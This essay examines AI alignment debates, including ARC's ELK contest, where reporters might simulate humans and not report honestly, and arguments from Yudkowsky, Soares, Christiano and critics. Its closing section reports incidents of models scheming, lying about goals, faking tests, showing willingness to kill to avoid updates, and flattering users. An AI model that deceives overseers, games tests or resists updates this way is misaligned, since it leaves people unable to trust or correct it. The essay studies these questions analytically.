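ARC paid for proposals it could still defeat, which makes sense if the purpose was to find out what an objection depends on. At the start of the contest, the breaker's objection depended on human simulation being much easier than honest translation. Against the best of the "useful answers" proposals, it also depended on the world containing enough incidental detail to encode information in. Researchers can investigate that extra claim, and if it is false, one of those proposals might work. The objection that a sufficiently smart AI can do anything never needs an extra claim like this.

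Other prize-winning families of proposals required different additions. One would penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, working faster on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in much the same way, while the human simulator switches suddenly from "stolen" to "safe". To defeat this proposal, ARC imagined a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the text but completely changes the situation described, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

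Another family of proposals would train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, hoping that an honest reporter needs only a small update each time. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires an entirely new way of predicting, with no intermediate steps. An honest reporter would then have to learn to translate the new way of predicting all at once, and simulating a human might be easier for that part.

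In a third family of proposals, developers compress the predictor's state to remove whatever would let a reporter guess what people will believe. ARC described a way for the reporter to cheat but wasn't sure it was computationally feasible, and conceded that this proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

Most of the few counterexamples assume that simulating a human is easy, but the breaker had to add something different against each of the stronger proposals. So they don't quite amount to a single objection that works against every proposal.

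Deciding what counted as a new assumption was also difficult. One version of a strategy lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to look at. Its counterexample had the same structure as one in the original report but wasn't technically the same. ARC found it unclear whether such entries deserved a prize, though most had other ingredients that settled the matter. It acknowledged many fuzzy judgement calls and "slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest", and didn't plan to correct its mistakes. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. The counterexamples are therefore better evidence than the list of winners, because anyone can check the assumptions a counterexample makes.

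### Does one counterexample defeat everything?

In the contest discussion, someone posted a rough proposal to reward the predictor for using human concepts, so that people examining its "digital brain" would find familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. Someone replied on ARC's behalf that the existing counterexamples should cover it. The most accurate predictor might be completely incomprehensible, in which case a developer who insisted on familiar concepts would get a worse predictor and lose out to a developer who didn't.

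This raised the question of why that wasn't a very general counterexample. Once the breaker assumes that the human simulator is simpler and faster, every remedy has to push the model towards something slower and more complicated. Every remedy should then make a developer less competitive, so the same objection should defeat them all.

ARC answered that the cost depends on which part of the system developers change. The predictor does the valuable work, and a competitor will train it in whatever way works best. The reporter is an addition that might cost, say, 10 units for every 100 spent on the predictor, so doubling its cost would raise the total only from 110 to 120. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could hurt competitiveness much more, because it might rule out the concepts that make the predictor's reasoning efficient. For ELK, competitiveness therefore means mainly that developers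 can't change how they train the predictor.

This answers the question well as asked, because the objection about expense applies to a definite class of schemes and a builder can avoid it by leaving the predictor alone. The builder can then use an expensive reporter, but nobody had shown how to make one honest. When another commenter asked for a strategy that would solve ELK with unacceptable drawbacks, ARC replied that developers who didn't need superhuman capabilities could train the model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will happen. ARC knew of no way to keep those capabilities and get honesty just by using a lot more computing power, and guessed that finding one would be most of the work of solving ELK.

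The proposal about human concepts also shows how a vague proposal can lead to a vague objection. ARC said the proposal might work if the people examining the digital brain were good enough at their job, but that its success would then depend mostly on discoveries they had yet to make. If a builder relies on those people to think of something clever, ARC said, the counterexample will be something like "they don't think of anything clever". That objection is nearly worthless, but the breaker can't offer a better one until the builder says what the people will do.

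### An outsider's proof that ELK is impossible

One entrant, a newcomer to AI safety who posted as throwaway8238, argued that ELK, as ARC stated it, has no solution. ARC sent a short reply that didn't address the argument, so the entrant published the argument and asked whether it was "not even wrong", a phrase for ideas too confused to count as mistaken.

The argument reduces the diamond vault to two true-or-false facts. The Observable is true if something that looks like a diamond is present. The Secret is true if that thing is a fake. An agent can read both and has to say whether there is a real diamond. The people training it can read only the Observable, and they know nothing about how the agent works.

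| Observable | Secret | Honest answer | Answer that copies the Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Yes | Yes |
| True | True | No | Yes |
| False | Either | No | No |

The first two rows look identical to the trainers. If they reward "yes" in one, they have to reward it in the other, so they can't teach the agent to tell a real diamond from a fake. They might do better if they knew that fakes were rare, but throwaway8238 pointed out that the dangerous cases are the ones where the trainers don't know this. The conclusion was that researchers must give up one of the assumptions, most naturally the assumption that they don't know how the agent works.

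A reader replied that the argument had simplified the problem until nobody could solve it, because two true-or-false facts contain no pattern for the agent to extend. In the original problem, people can't follow a long and complicated series of events, but they can follow short and simple ones. They can label those correctly and hope that the agent extends the pattern to the harder cases.

The table also omits that the agent that copies the Observable never uses the Secret. A coauthor of the ELK report explained elsewhere that they count a model as knowing a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to do better in training. The vault's predictor meets this criterion, but the copying agent doesn't, so the agent's wrong answer doesn't conceal anything it knows. The coauthor also said that attempts to prove ELK impossible very often rely on murky cases like this.

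In the comments, throwaway8238 went through six families of proposals and objected to four of them that "The Secret is still unmanaged". For example, a reporter limited to one yes-or-no answer could still leak information through the time it took to reply. The other two families, which included the series of reporters, relied on assuming some structure inside the AI, as did the requirement of continuous answers. But ARC had never forbidden such assumptions. Its announcement said that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that developers would probably have to "open up the black box" and train on the model's internal structure. Another commenter had assumed that the problem needed to be relaxed and thought the whole challenge was finding interesting ways to do so.

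I would not put this argument in the same class as "it can do absolutely whatever".

 

When asked whether anyone can elicit latent knowledge from an arbitrary AI, throwaway8238 answered "No", but for an AI built with a particular technique and running on particular hardware, "Possibly, tell me more". That second answer correctly gives an escape condition, but the objection goes no further. Builders learned from the random-seed counterexample that variety wasn't enough and that answers had to be useful, and entrants had proposals that continued from there. "The Secret is still unmanaged" applies about equally to a crude proposal and a sophisticated one, so a builder can't use it to judge which is closer to working.

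### ELK in 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. There is still no solution, but the reasons for the difficulty are clearer.

The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 supports ARC's suspicion that better data isn't enough. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels, and may end up repeating the engineer's verdict even on bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. All of ARC's counterexamples relied on a mismatch between the model's concepts and a human's. The theorem assumes no such mismatch, so removing the mismatch wouldn't be enough to make training on behaviour safe.

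However, many of the 2022 prize-winners tried to favour the honest reporter by looking at how it used the predictor's activations, and the theorem doesn't cover strategies that favour reporters on this basis. The case against those proposals still consists of ARC's informal counterexamples, which make pessimistic assumptions. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but hope that others will propose and test some.

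*Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach to ELK, which was to search for the reason behind particular correlations in a model's output and so locate what the model was tracking. ARC now works on the more basic problem of how to find such explanations at all.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the center's current plan. Researchers would watch a model during training and record each new structure as it appears. They would use these records to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The plan depends on "mechanistic" estimates, which are made without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose someone wants to know what share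 of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 60 out of 100 tested numbers do. An ordinary estimate would be 60 per cent, but a mechanistic one might stay very close to a theoretical expectation of 50 per cent, because the test covered only 100 numbers. A method that does not generalise from tested cases is a natural response to the human simulator, which is dangerous because it behaves well on every case that people can test.

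The plan also addresses the scrambled human simulator. If training could produce scrambled weights, inspecting the finished model might be hopeless, so the researchers want to see the structures as they form. This is still mostly an aspiration, and the researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. Work on detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, the part closest to the original ELK problem, is "mostly on the back burner".

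The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on simple networks with random weights, where it can often estimate the average output more efficiently than by running the network on samples. ARC has also started a new contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for these networks. Entrants can measure improvements themselves, whereas entrants in 2022 had to wait for ARC to decide whether their proposals needed a new counterexample.

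Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that a good enough explanation of a model's accuracy would let developers predict when the model will stop being accurate, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He is fairly confident that such explanations exist, but thinks the odds that finding them is tractable are less than even. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He calls the plan a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

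## The view that a general principle can rule out schemes without finding the flaw

In ARC's contest, the breaker had to find a counterexample to each family of proposals. Physicists can reject perpetual motion machines without finding the flaw in each one. Suppose an inventor shows a physicist a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outwards on the way down and fold inwards on the way up, so the falling weights have more leverage than the rising ones, and the inventor expects the wheel to turn for ever while grinding corn. The design fails because more of the weights are on the rising side at any moment, which cancels the extra leverage. But the physicist can reject it without knowing that, and if the inventor adds magnets, she can reject the new design without working out what is wrong with the magnets.

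She would do poorly as a breaker under the ELK rules, because she can't say which part fails. She is still right, and she can answer many inventors quickly.

Her confidence comes from the law of conservation of energy, which is exact. Over a complete cycle, a machine can't give out more energy than it takes in, and anyone can measure both. Scientists have confirmed the law in steam engines, batteries, chemical reactions and living animals, mostly for reasons unrelated to testing inventors' claims. They also know which machines it rules out. A clock that winds itself using changes in air pressure may run for years, and the physicist has no objection, because the energy comes from the air.

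It is easy to get this last part wrong. In an online discussion about whether AI has laws like these, one reader wrote that thermodynamics forbids any engine more efficient than a Carnot engine, an idealised engine that turns heat into work. Another reader pointed out that the limit applies only to heat engines. If a heat engine works between a hot temperature and a cold one, both in kelvin, the largest share of the heat it can turn into work is

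1 − T_cold / T_hot

A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat it absorbs into work. A good electric motor turns more than 90 per cent of its energy into work without breaking any physical law, because it doesn't run on heat. Anyone who forgot that the limit applies only to heat engines would wrongly reject the motor.

Some researchers think they know principles that rule out alignment schemes in much the same way. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works.

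### Moving the flaw around

An inventor can keep repairing a perpetual motion machine for years, because each repair moves the problem somewhere else. Yudkowsky thought something similar was happening with iterated amplification, Christiano's plan to break hard questions into easier ones. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he says Christiano's replies sometimes answered part of an objection in ways that seemed to make other difficulties worse. His "global objection" was that he couldn't see any one consistent way to fill in the details that would make the whole scheme work.

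In a later discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky gave an example of how a proposal can hide this problem. Someone proposes a general AI that "just helps humans instead of replacing them". When asked how powerful it is, the defender imagines an AI that hands people complete recipes for building molecular machines, and says it is powerful enough to change the world. When asked how safe it is, the defender imagines an AI that gives a mathematician a hint, and says it is very safe. Both answers are reasonable, but they describe different AIs. A critic can raise this objection against any scheme, and a builder can answer it by describing one AI and sticking to that description.

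Yudkowsky has since used the perpetual motion comparison against a plan to let AI systems do alignment research. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Developers can often train a model to solve a problem if they can check whether it has been solved, but if their checks have holes, the model will learn to exploit them. He suspected that a long, complicated paper that didn't explain how to get around this was like a perpetual motion machine so elaborate that its inventor had lost track of the energy.

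The plan's author answered that developers would train an AI to simulate a top researcher working for three months. Copies of it would then build and check a simulation of six months' work, and so on up to decades, with each step small enough to manage. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. The author accepted that this might happen by default, and said that preventing it in the earliest simulations was most of the problem people had to solve. Neither persuaded the other, but by starting from a general question they had quickly reached the step that mattered. The main advantage of arguing from a principle is that a critic can do this without first studying every detail, just as a physicist can ask where a machine's energy comes from without examining each part.

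### What has expected utility theory predicted?

Yudkowsky often argues from expected utility theory. During a long online conversation in 2021, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether the theory deserves so much trust. Ngo was more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky and spent much of the time trying to find out exactly what Yudkowsky believed.

An agent that follows the theory gives every possible outcome a value, its utility, and chooses the action a for which this sum over outcomes o is largest:

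Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. An agent whose preferences don't fit any such probabilities and utilities can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose it would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the apple. After three trades it has its apple back and has spent three pence. Yudkowsky suggested that people might understand the theory by working through a few dozen puzzles of this kind.

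Yudkowsky doesn't think an agent has to do these calculations consciously. Anything that weighs possible futures and uses the weights to decide what to do fits the pattern, and he expects an AI that can carry out very ambitious plans to fit it too. Such an AI would look for ways around whatever blocked its goal. If he is right, a scheme that promises enormous power without this danger is impossible, or nearly so. When Shah summarised Ngo's hope that a fairly limited AI could do alignment research better than people, Yudkowsky compared it to asking for "nonwet water". He said much the same about an AI that only writes plans for people to carry out. If its plans are too weak to matter, the AI is useless, and a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous if it aims at the wrong thing, whoever carries it out.

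Yudkowsky complained that the people he argued with had no experience of using a simple generalisation that correctly covers new cases. So when he said that some unlikely-looking thing was an example of his principle, they assumed he was doing what people do when they blame capitalism for everything wrong with the world. People can stretch that claim to cover any number of cases, but Yudkowsky called such talk "non-expectation-constraining" because it doesn't tell anyone what to expect.

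I think this explains well how a deep generalisation differs from an empty one, but it doesn't help a listener tell which one he is hearing.

 

Ngo was in that position, so he asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution shaped people to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo said he was asking about predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the theory rarely gets credit for any, because its deep predictions overlap with shallow ones people have already made.

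Yudkowsky's example was evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. A sceptic replies that everyone already knew people enjoy sex, so this is common sense and not an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thought the sceptic had failed to imagine how things could have been different. If evolution hadn't shaped minds, animals might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

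A well-known fact can be strong evidence for a theory if it would be unlikely were the theory false. Ngo agreed that fitting old data counts. But people who already know the answer can easily convince themselves that their theory implied it, and he pointed out that many have misapplied evolutionary psychology. Without advance predictions, it is very hard to judge who has made this mistake. Yudkowsky also offered everyday predictions, such as that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a rule that stops them making it. Ngo didn't think these were enough. Almost any account of human behaviour would predict the same things, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

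Ngo expected a deep theory to make new predictions, because deep theories "tend to shed light in all sorts of unexpected places". Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and human beings, and everyone has already seen how both turned out. He said people can either reason carefully about those two or profess modesty while relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought having so few data points made it more worrying that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about them.

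Yudkowsky then conceded that he wasn't as certain as a physicist. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and they wouldn't be having the debate. Instead, he would say how things looked to him and watch for a miracle. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and sets off, but with less confidence than if he had a map.

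In later comments, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is a way of reasoning, so people don't expect it to make predictions of that kind. Yudkowsky thought people should instead ask how we know that the case at hand resembles the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense, since it was in Yudkowsky's head. He would have the same difficulty if the investor George Soros claimed that something followed from his theory of reflexivity. Ngo wanted predictions because they help to separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

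Another participant suggested that people can recognise a bad grand theory by its counterexamples. Someone who sees advanced AI as the next stage of capitalism, for instance, has to explain what happens if an AI kills everyone or ends all competition. Ngo thought the theorist could easily reply that capitalism had been growing more destructive all along, or, like Marx, that it contains the seeds of its own destruction. Ngo didn't mind Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but was asking what other people should believe when they don't have time to acquire them.

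### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's view of deep theories, responded to Ngo's challenge in the comments with a prediction about the chemistry of bacteria. He said he hadn't seen any experimental results that tested it.

A bacterium needs energy, which it carries in a molecule called ATP, along with amino acids, membrane fats and other materials. It can often turn one material into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any given time a biologist could assign each material a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

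Suppose one reaction spends a unit of ATP to turn A into B, and another turns B back into A. If v stands for value, and the spent ATP is worth nothing, the cell should run the first reaction only if

v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(ATP)

and the second only if

v(A) ≥ v(B)

Both can hold only if v(ATP) is zero or less, which would mean that energy is worthless to the cell. So the cell should shut down one of the two reactions. Wentworth called this simple case obvious. The theory extends it to any number of reactions, where it is much harder to see by eye whether one set of values fits them all. A biologist could check by measuring which reactions a cell is running.

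This tests utility but not expected utility, which also involves probabilities. To test expected utility, Wentworth suggested looking at resources an organism stores, such as fat. The value of stored fat should be a weighted average of its value in each environment the organism might face next, and the weights should be consistent across resources. He admitted he had worked out this part in less detail.

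Wentworth also expected exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change, especially in their signalling networks. If a cell seemed to waste energy, he predicted that researchers would find it was doing something useful that they hadn't understood. One reader worried that this made the theory compatible with any result. Wentworth replied that if researchers investigated the anomaly and found no such use, it would be "a very big strike" against the theory. That makes the prediction falsifiable, though a defender could always ask the researchers to keep looking.

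If the prediction succeeded, it would be evidence that selecting for performance tends to produce things that use their resources consistently, even without a brain. This bears on AI because training also selects for performance. But a biologist who thought only that natural selection removes waste would expect much the same result. The experiment also couldn't show that a trained AI will pursue goals in the wider world or that those goals will be bad, and the case against alignment schemes depends on both claims.

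### The obstacle Soares says most plans miss

Soares uses a more specific principle, the sharp left turn, the idea that an AI's alignment will fail to keep up with its abilities. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he applies it to about a dozen approaches. His precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to have offspring, but they invented birth control once they became generally capable. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he says that working out how to aim a generally capable AI at anything looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it.

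One of the plans is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can simply ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI pursuing even that goal, although diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Truth is much harder to define, because it depends on what the AI's listeners believe and on what counts as misleading them. So the plan requires solving a harder version of an unsolved problem. Soares can say this without finding a faulty step, much as a physicist can reject a machine by showing that it would power another impossible one. But his argument is weaker than the physicist's, because it shows only that the plan is hard, not that it is impossible.

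He has two complaints about ELK. First, an AI's new abilities might not come from the training process, just as most of what people know now comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and developers might then be unable to train the bad behaviour away quickly. Second, the AI's concepts might change too fast for the reporter to follow. He imagines someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learns to read what the animals see, then finds that the latest ones have started thinking about abstract mathematics.

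Another plan, from Eric Drexler, is to divide the work among many narrow AI services, none of which has goals of its own. Soares mostly expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain the whole alignment problem.

Soares thinks some research could address the problem. He believes Wentworth's work on natural abstractions would solve a large part of it if the work succeeded, although he doubts that it will. Wentworth hopes that the world itself determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to identify the concepts of even a very alien mind. Soares would also count interpretability research as addressing the problem if it aimed to understand an AI well enough to redirect it after the sharp left turn. These exceptions make his objection much more useful than the claim that a smart enough AI can do anything, because a builder can see from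 them that Soares wants a way to keep an AI aimed at a chosen concept while its thinking changes. He also warns that he wrote the other side of most of the dialogues himself and has probably misunderstood some of the plans.

Christiano thought the part about ELK was too vague to be helpful, because Soares hadn't said what the new source of abilities would look like or why it would cause problems that ordinary training doesn't. Christiano said ARC's researchers regularly write down particular ways an AI's abilities might extend to new situations, such as longer chains of valid logic, or trial and error after its release. They then ask whether a given alignment scheme would extend to those situations too. If they find a gap, they add it to their list of problems.

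Christiano went through several possible sources of new abilities. The AI might search internally for plans that work, or patterns of thought inside it might compete until the most powerful took over. It might also choose better ways of thinking, or design new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems but saw none that was fatal to his approach. He thought Soares's worry about concepts changing too fast might be only a claim that nobody will solve ELK. He wanted to know what computation the AI was running, why it would stay accurate in new situations, and why the reporter wouldn't.

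A commenter then offered the example of a language model with frozen parameters, a place to store notes and a simple program that gives it goals. The model writes down ideas, tests them, records the results and uses them to write better prompts for itself. The system might become far more capable without further training, and outpace a reporter whose parameters are also frozen. The commenter didn't claim that this was particularly likely. But a builder can check an ELK scheme against it, which is what Christiano had asked for, and it illustrates Soares's first complaint fairly directly.

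Wentworth defended the less concrete approach. Researchers often sense the same bottleneck in one plan after another before they can describe it, and he thought it wasteful to ignore that evidence. He compared ignoring it to claiming to have no idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a full clinical trial is complete.

Christiano replied that he was asking only for examples of the difficulty and of how it defeats particular approaches, not for anything formal. He imagined a cryptographer trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting messages between two people, and a sceptic who tells her that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The remark is true but doesn't help her. Wentworth's vaccine comparison also partly supports Christiano. People can make a good guess about an updated vaccine because researchers have already tested the earlier one, but nobody has watched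 an AI go through a sharp left turn.

### The claim that AI preferences will always miss

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences won't match ours however developers train it, at least with anything like current techniques. They make this argument in Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website, the chapter covers questions such as why training an AI to be helpful wouldn't simply remove its wrong desires.

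In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the core argument. Current techniques produce an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training. Such an AI would most want a world that people would consider almost worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and get what it wants, so building one leads to that world.

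On this view, getting an AI's values nearly right isn't enough. Another page on the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, considers AIs that do care about people getting what they want. One grants every wish without safeguards, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for human extinction. Another keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, but most of them ruin their own minds or lives with foolish wishes. A third satisfies all our apparent preferences, including spiteful and vengeful ones we might have outgrown.

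Barnett and colleagues dispute the book's evidence, but Carlsmith's main objection is about which AIs the argument covers. He is willing to accept that almost any error is disastrous in an AI that nobody can correct and that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. But he doesn't think developers should build that kind of AI. He wants one that follows instructions safely and refuses opportunities to seize power. He thinks such an AI could have quite strange motives and still be safe. Similarly, people can rely on an image classifier for many purposes even though it makes some mistakes that no person would make.

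Yudkowsky and Soares also consider this a better target for now, but they expect developers to miss it too. That prediction needs a further argument, because the examples of badly granted wishes don't show that an AI will disobey an instruction to stop. Carlsmith also thinks the alternative, relying on strange drives to restrain an AI smarter than people, would be extremely dangerous.

The phrase "current techniques" has a similar difficulty. One reader had taken it to include whatever the AI companies were planning. After reading about a plan that might not count, the reader decided the book's title was basically reasonable but perhaps not literally true. A physicist doesn't have this problem with the self-winding clock, because she can check whether energy is entering it.

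### How far the comparison with physics carries

The mathematics of expected utility theory is as exact as anything in thermodynamics, but it does not establish that a trained AI will behave roughly as the theory describes, or that the AI's goals will be wrong. Yudkowsky recognised the first gap when he said people should ask how we know a real thing resembles the abstraction. His answer relies mainly on humans and natural selection, which provide some evidence, but far less than physicists have for the conservation of energy.

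In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. By 2021 deep learning had produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast can fail even though the abstraction is sound. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions openly.

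Alignment researchers don't agree about the sharp left turn the way physicists agree about which machines conservation of energy rules out. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* predicts that future advances will resemble past ones and won't completely break existing alignment techniques. Even people who share the worry disagree about the reasons for it. *Foom & Doom 2* expects severe alignment problems of this kind but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and it attributes the difference partly to disagreement over the comparison with evolution and over how narrow a target developers have to hit. Soares says his model doesn't predict much more advance evidence than we already have, so he can't offer doubters an experiment that would soon settle the matter.

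A critic with a principle like this can do part of what the physicist does. He can ask every builder what will keep an AI aimed at its goal as its abilities grow, or how people will get good advice that they can't check, and he can reasonably be suspicious of a long proposal that never mentions the question. But the physicist can also reject the drawings without reading them. A critic who has only the sharp left turn or expected utility theory has to read the builder's answer. To reject an alignment scheme unread, he would need something closer to the theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved, which states its assumptions and covers every scheme that meets them.

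## The view that an objection must make predictions that could fail

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nothing like the physicist's record of tests behind it. Their November 2025 essay responds mainly to that book because they knew of no other text that came as close to a standard case for AI doom.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that makes predictions about AI systems people can already examine. They don't expect anyone to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligent AI will do, because nobody can check it until such an AI exists. In the chapter with the book's main argument, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more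 than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no research on real models.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting their theory to events afterwards. Both men wrote about alignment long before chatbots existed. According to the essay, neither foresaw language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, yet both have maintained that their theories were compatible with this all along. The essay leaves open whether the two men reinterpreted their old claims or had always worded them vaguely enough to fit anything.

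The three critics have an interest in the outcome because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy. Besiroglu and Erdil came from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *You Better Mechanize* that many people worried about AI risk were unhappy about the move. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader said it was hard to take in good faith because its writers ran "an AI acceleration company". Barnett answered that he does work to accelerate AI, but that he had been publicly arguing against the case for doom since at least 2023, before he had any plans for a company. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares also earn their living from their views, but a reader who distrusts both sides can still ask what the theory predicts.

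### The coworker's cookies

Barnett and colleagues think everyday experience already counts against the book. Millions of people use AI systems in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly.

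The essay answers that people could say this about anyone. Suppose a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everybody, and the cookies look the same either way. But without some specific reason to suspect her, the poisoning theory is implausible.

The suspicion that the coworker is a poisoner is implausible, but the cookies are barely evidence against it. A generous coworker and a careful poisoner would both bring them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Her colleagues eat the cookies because they already know that hardly anyone who bakes for an office is a murderer, a starting belief that statisticians call a prior. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, and unlike an AI in training, the coworker wasn't rewarded for months whenever she seemed generous. The example therefore shows that Yudkowsky and Soares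 can't get their suspicion from friendly behaviour alone, but it doesn't show how suspicious people should be before they see that behaviour.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum reader's response to the essay, reaches a similar conclusion. The reader agrees that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, since a pessimist can always say that a superintelligence will be unlike today's models, or that today's models are hiding something. But the reader thinks people's estimates of the danger mostly come from their priors. People who expect new technology to turn out safe find the arguments for doom too theoretical, while those who expect disaster find the optimists' arguments just as weak. The reader asked the safety community for verifiable claims, so that evidence could change people's minds in either direction.

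Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, made a related point to another critic of the book. Harms wrote that if the evidence for an idea is inconclusive, "that's a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". Later in the discussion, he imagined someone making a wild claim about the heavens before telescopes existed and supporting it with a convoluted argument. A listener could reasonably go on disbelieving the claim, but only because it seemed unlikely from the start, since a bad argument for the claim doesn't make it any less likely.

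Harms allowed an exception for theories that predict evidence which then fails to appear. He said that if someone's argument for doom had implied that every AI as large as Claude would be obviously sociopathic, it would be fair to count Claude's behaviour against that argument. Barnett and colleagues could accept this, but they would then ask what the theory does imply about Claude.

### Alien drives and human drives

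Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence about current models on the book's website. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they describe two kinds of AI. One deeply wants to help. The other has a tangle of strange drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. Both behave well most of the time, so the authors look at unusual cases, and they list six:

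- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, lied about its goals and left itself secret notes.
- Nine out of ten models, in a scenario invented by Anthropic, showed or acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks by faking tests.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
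- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what people should expect if making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, noting for example that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that a "human drives" theory explains the list better, and add that most chatbots, like most people, rarely do such things.

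The two sides compare the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of incidents this bad had a 5 per cent chance of appearing if niceness is easy to train, 30 per cent if AIs have alien drives and 60 per cent if they have human ones. The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by six to one, and human drives over alien drives by two to one. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about the first comparison and Barnett and colleagues about the second. Neither side wrote down such numbers before the incidents happened, so it is hard to say how much anyone should have learned from the incidents.

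Telling alien drives from human ones requires examples of behaviour that people seldom show. A commenter on the essay, who signs as S.K., suggested some. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok started calling itself MechaHitler, apparently after its developers told it only that it shouldn't avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Almost nobody given that instruction at work would react that way.

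The spirals are better evidence for alien drives than the blackmail is, because human drives are very unlikely to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar examples, such as a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. Others on their list are weaker, such as a model that claims to feel hunger pangs, which may only be repeating what people write. Carlsmith argues more generally that models plausibly acquire quite human-like ways of representing the world, because they start by learning from a vast amount of human writing. But an AI could understand honesty as people do and still not care about it.

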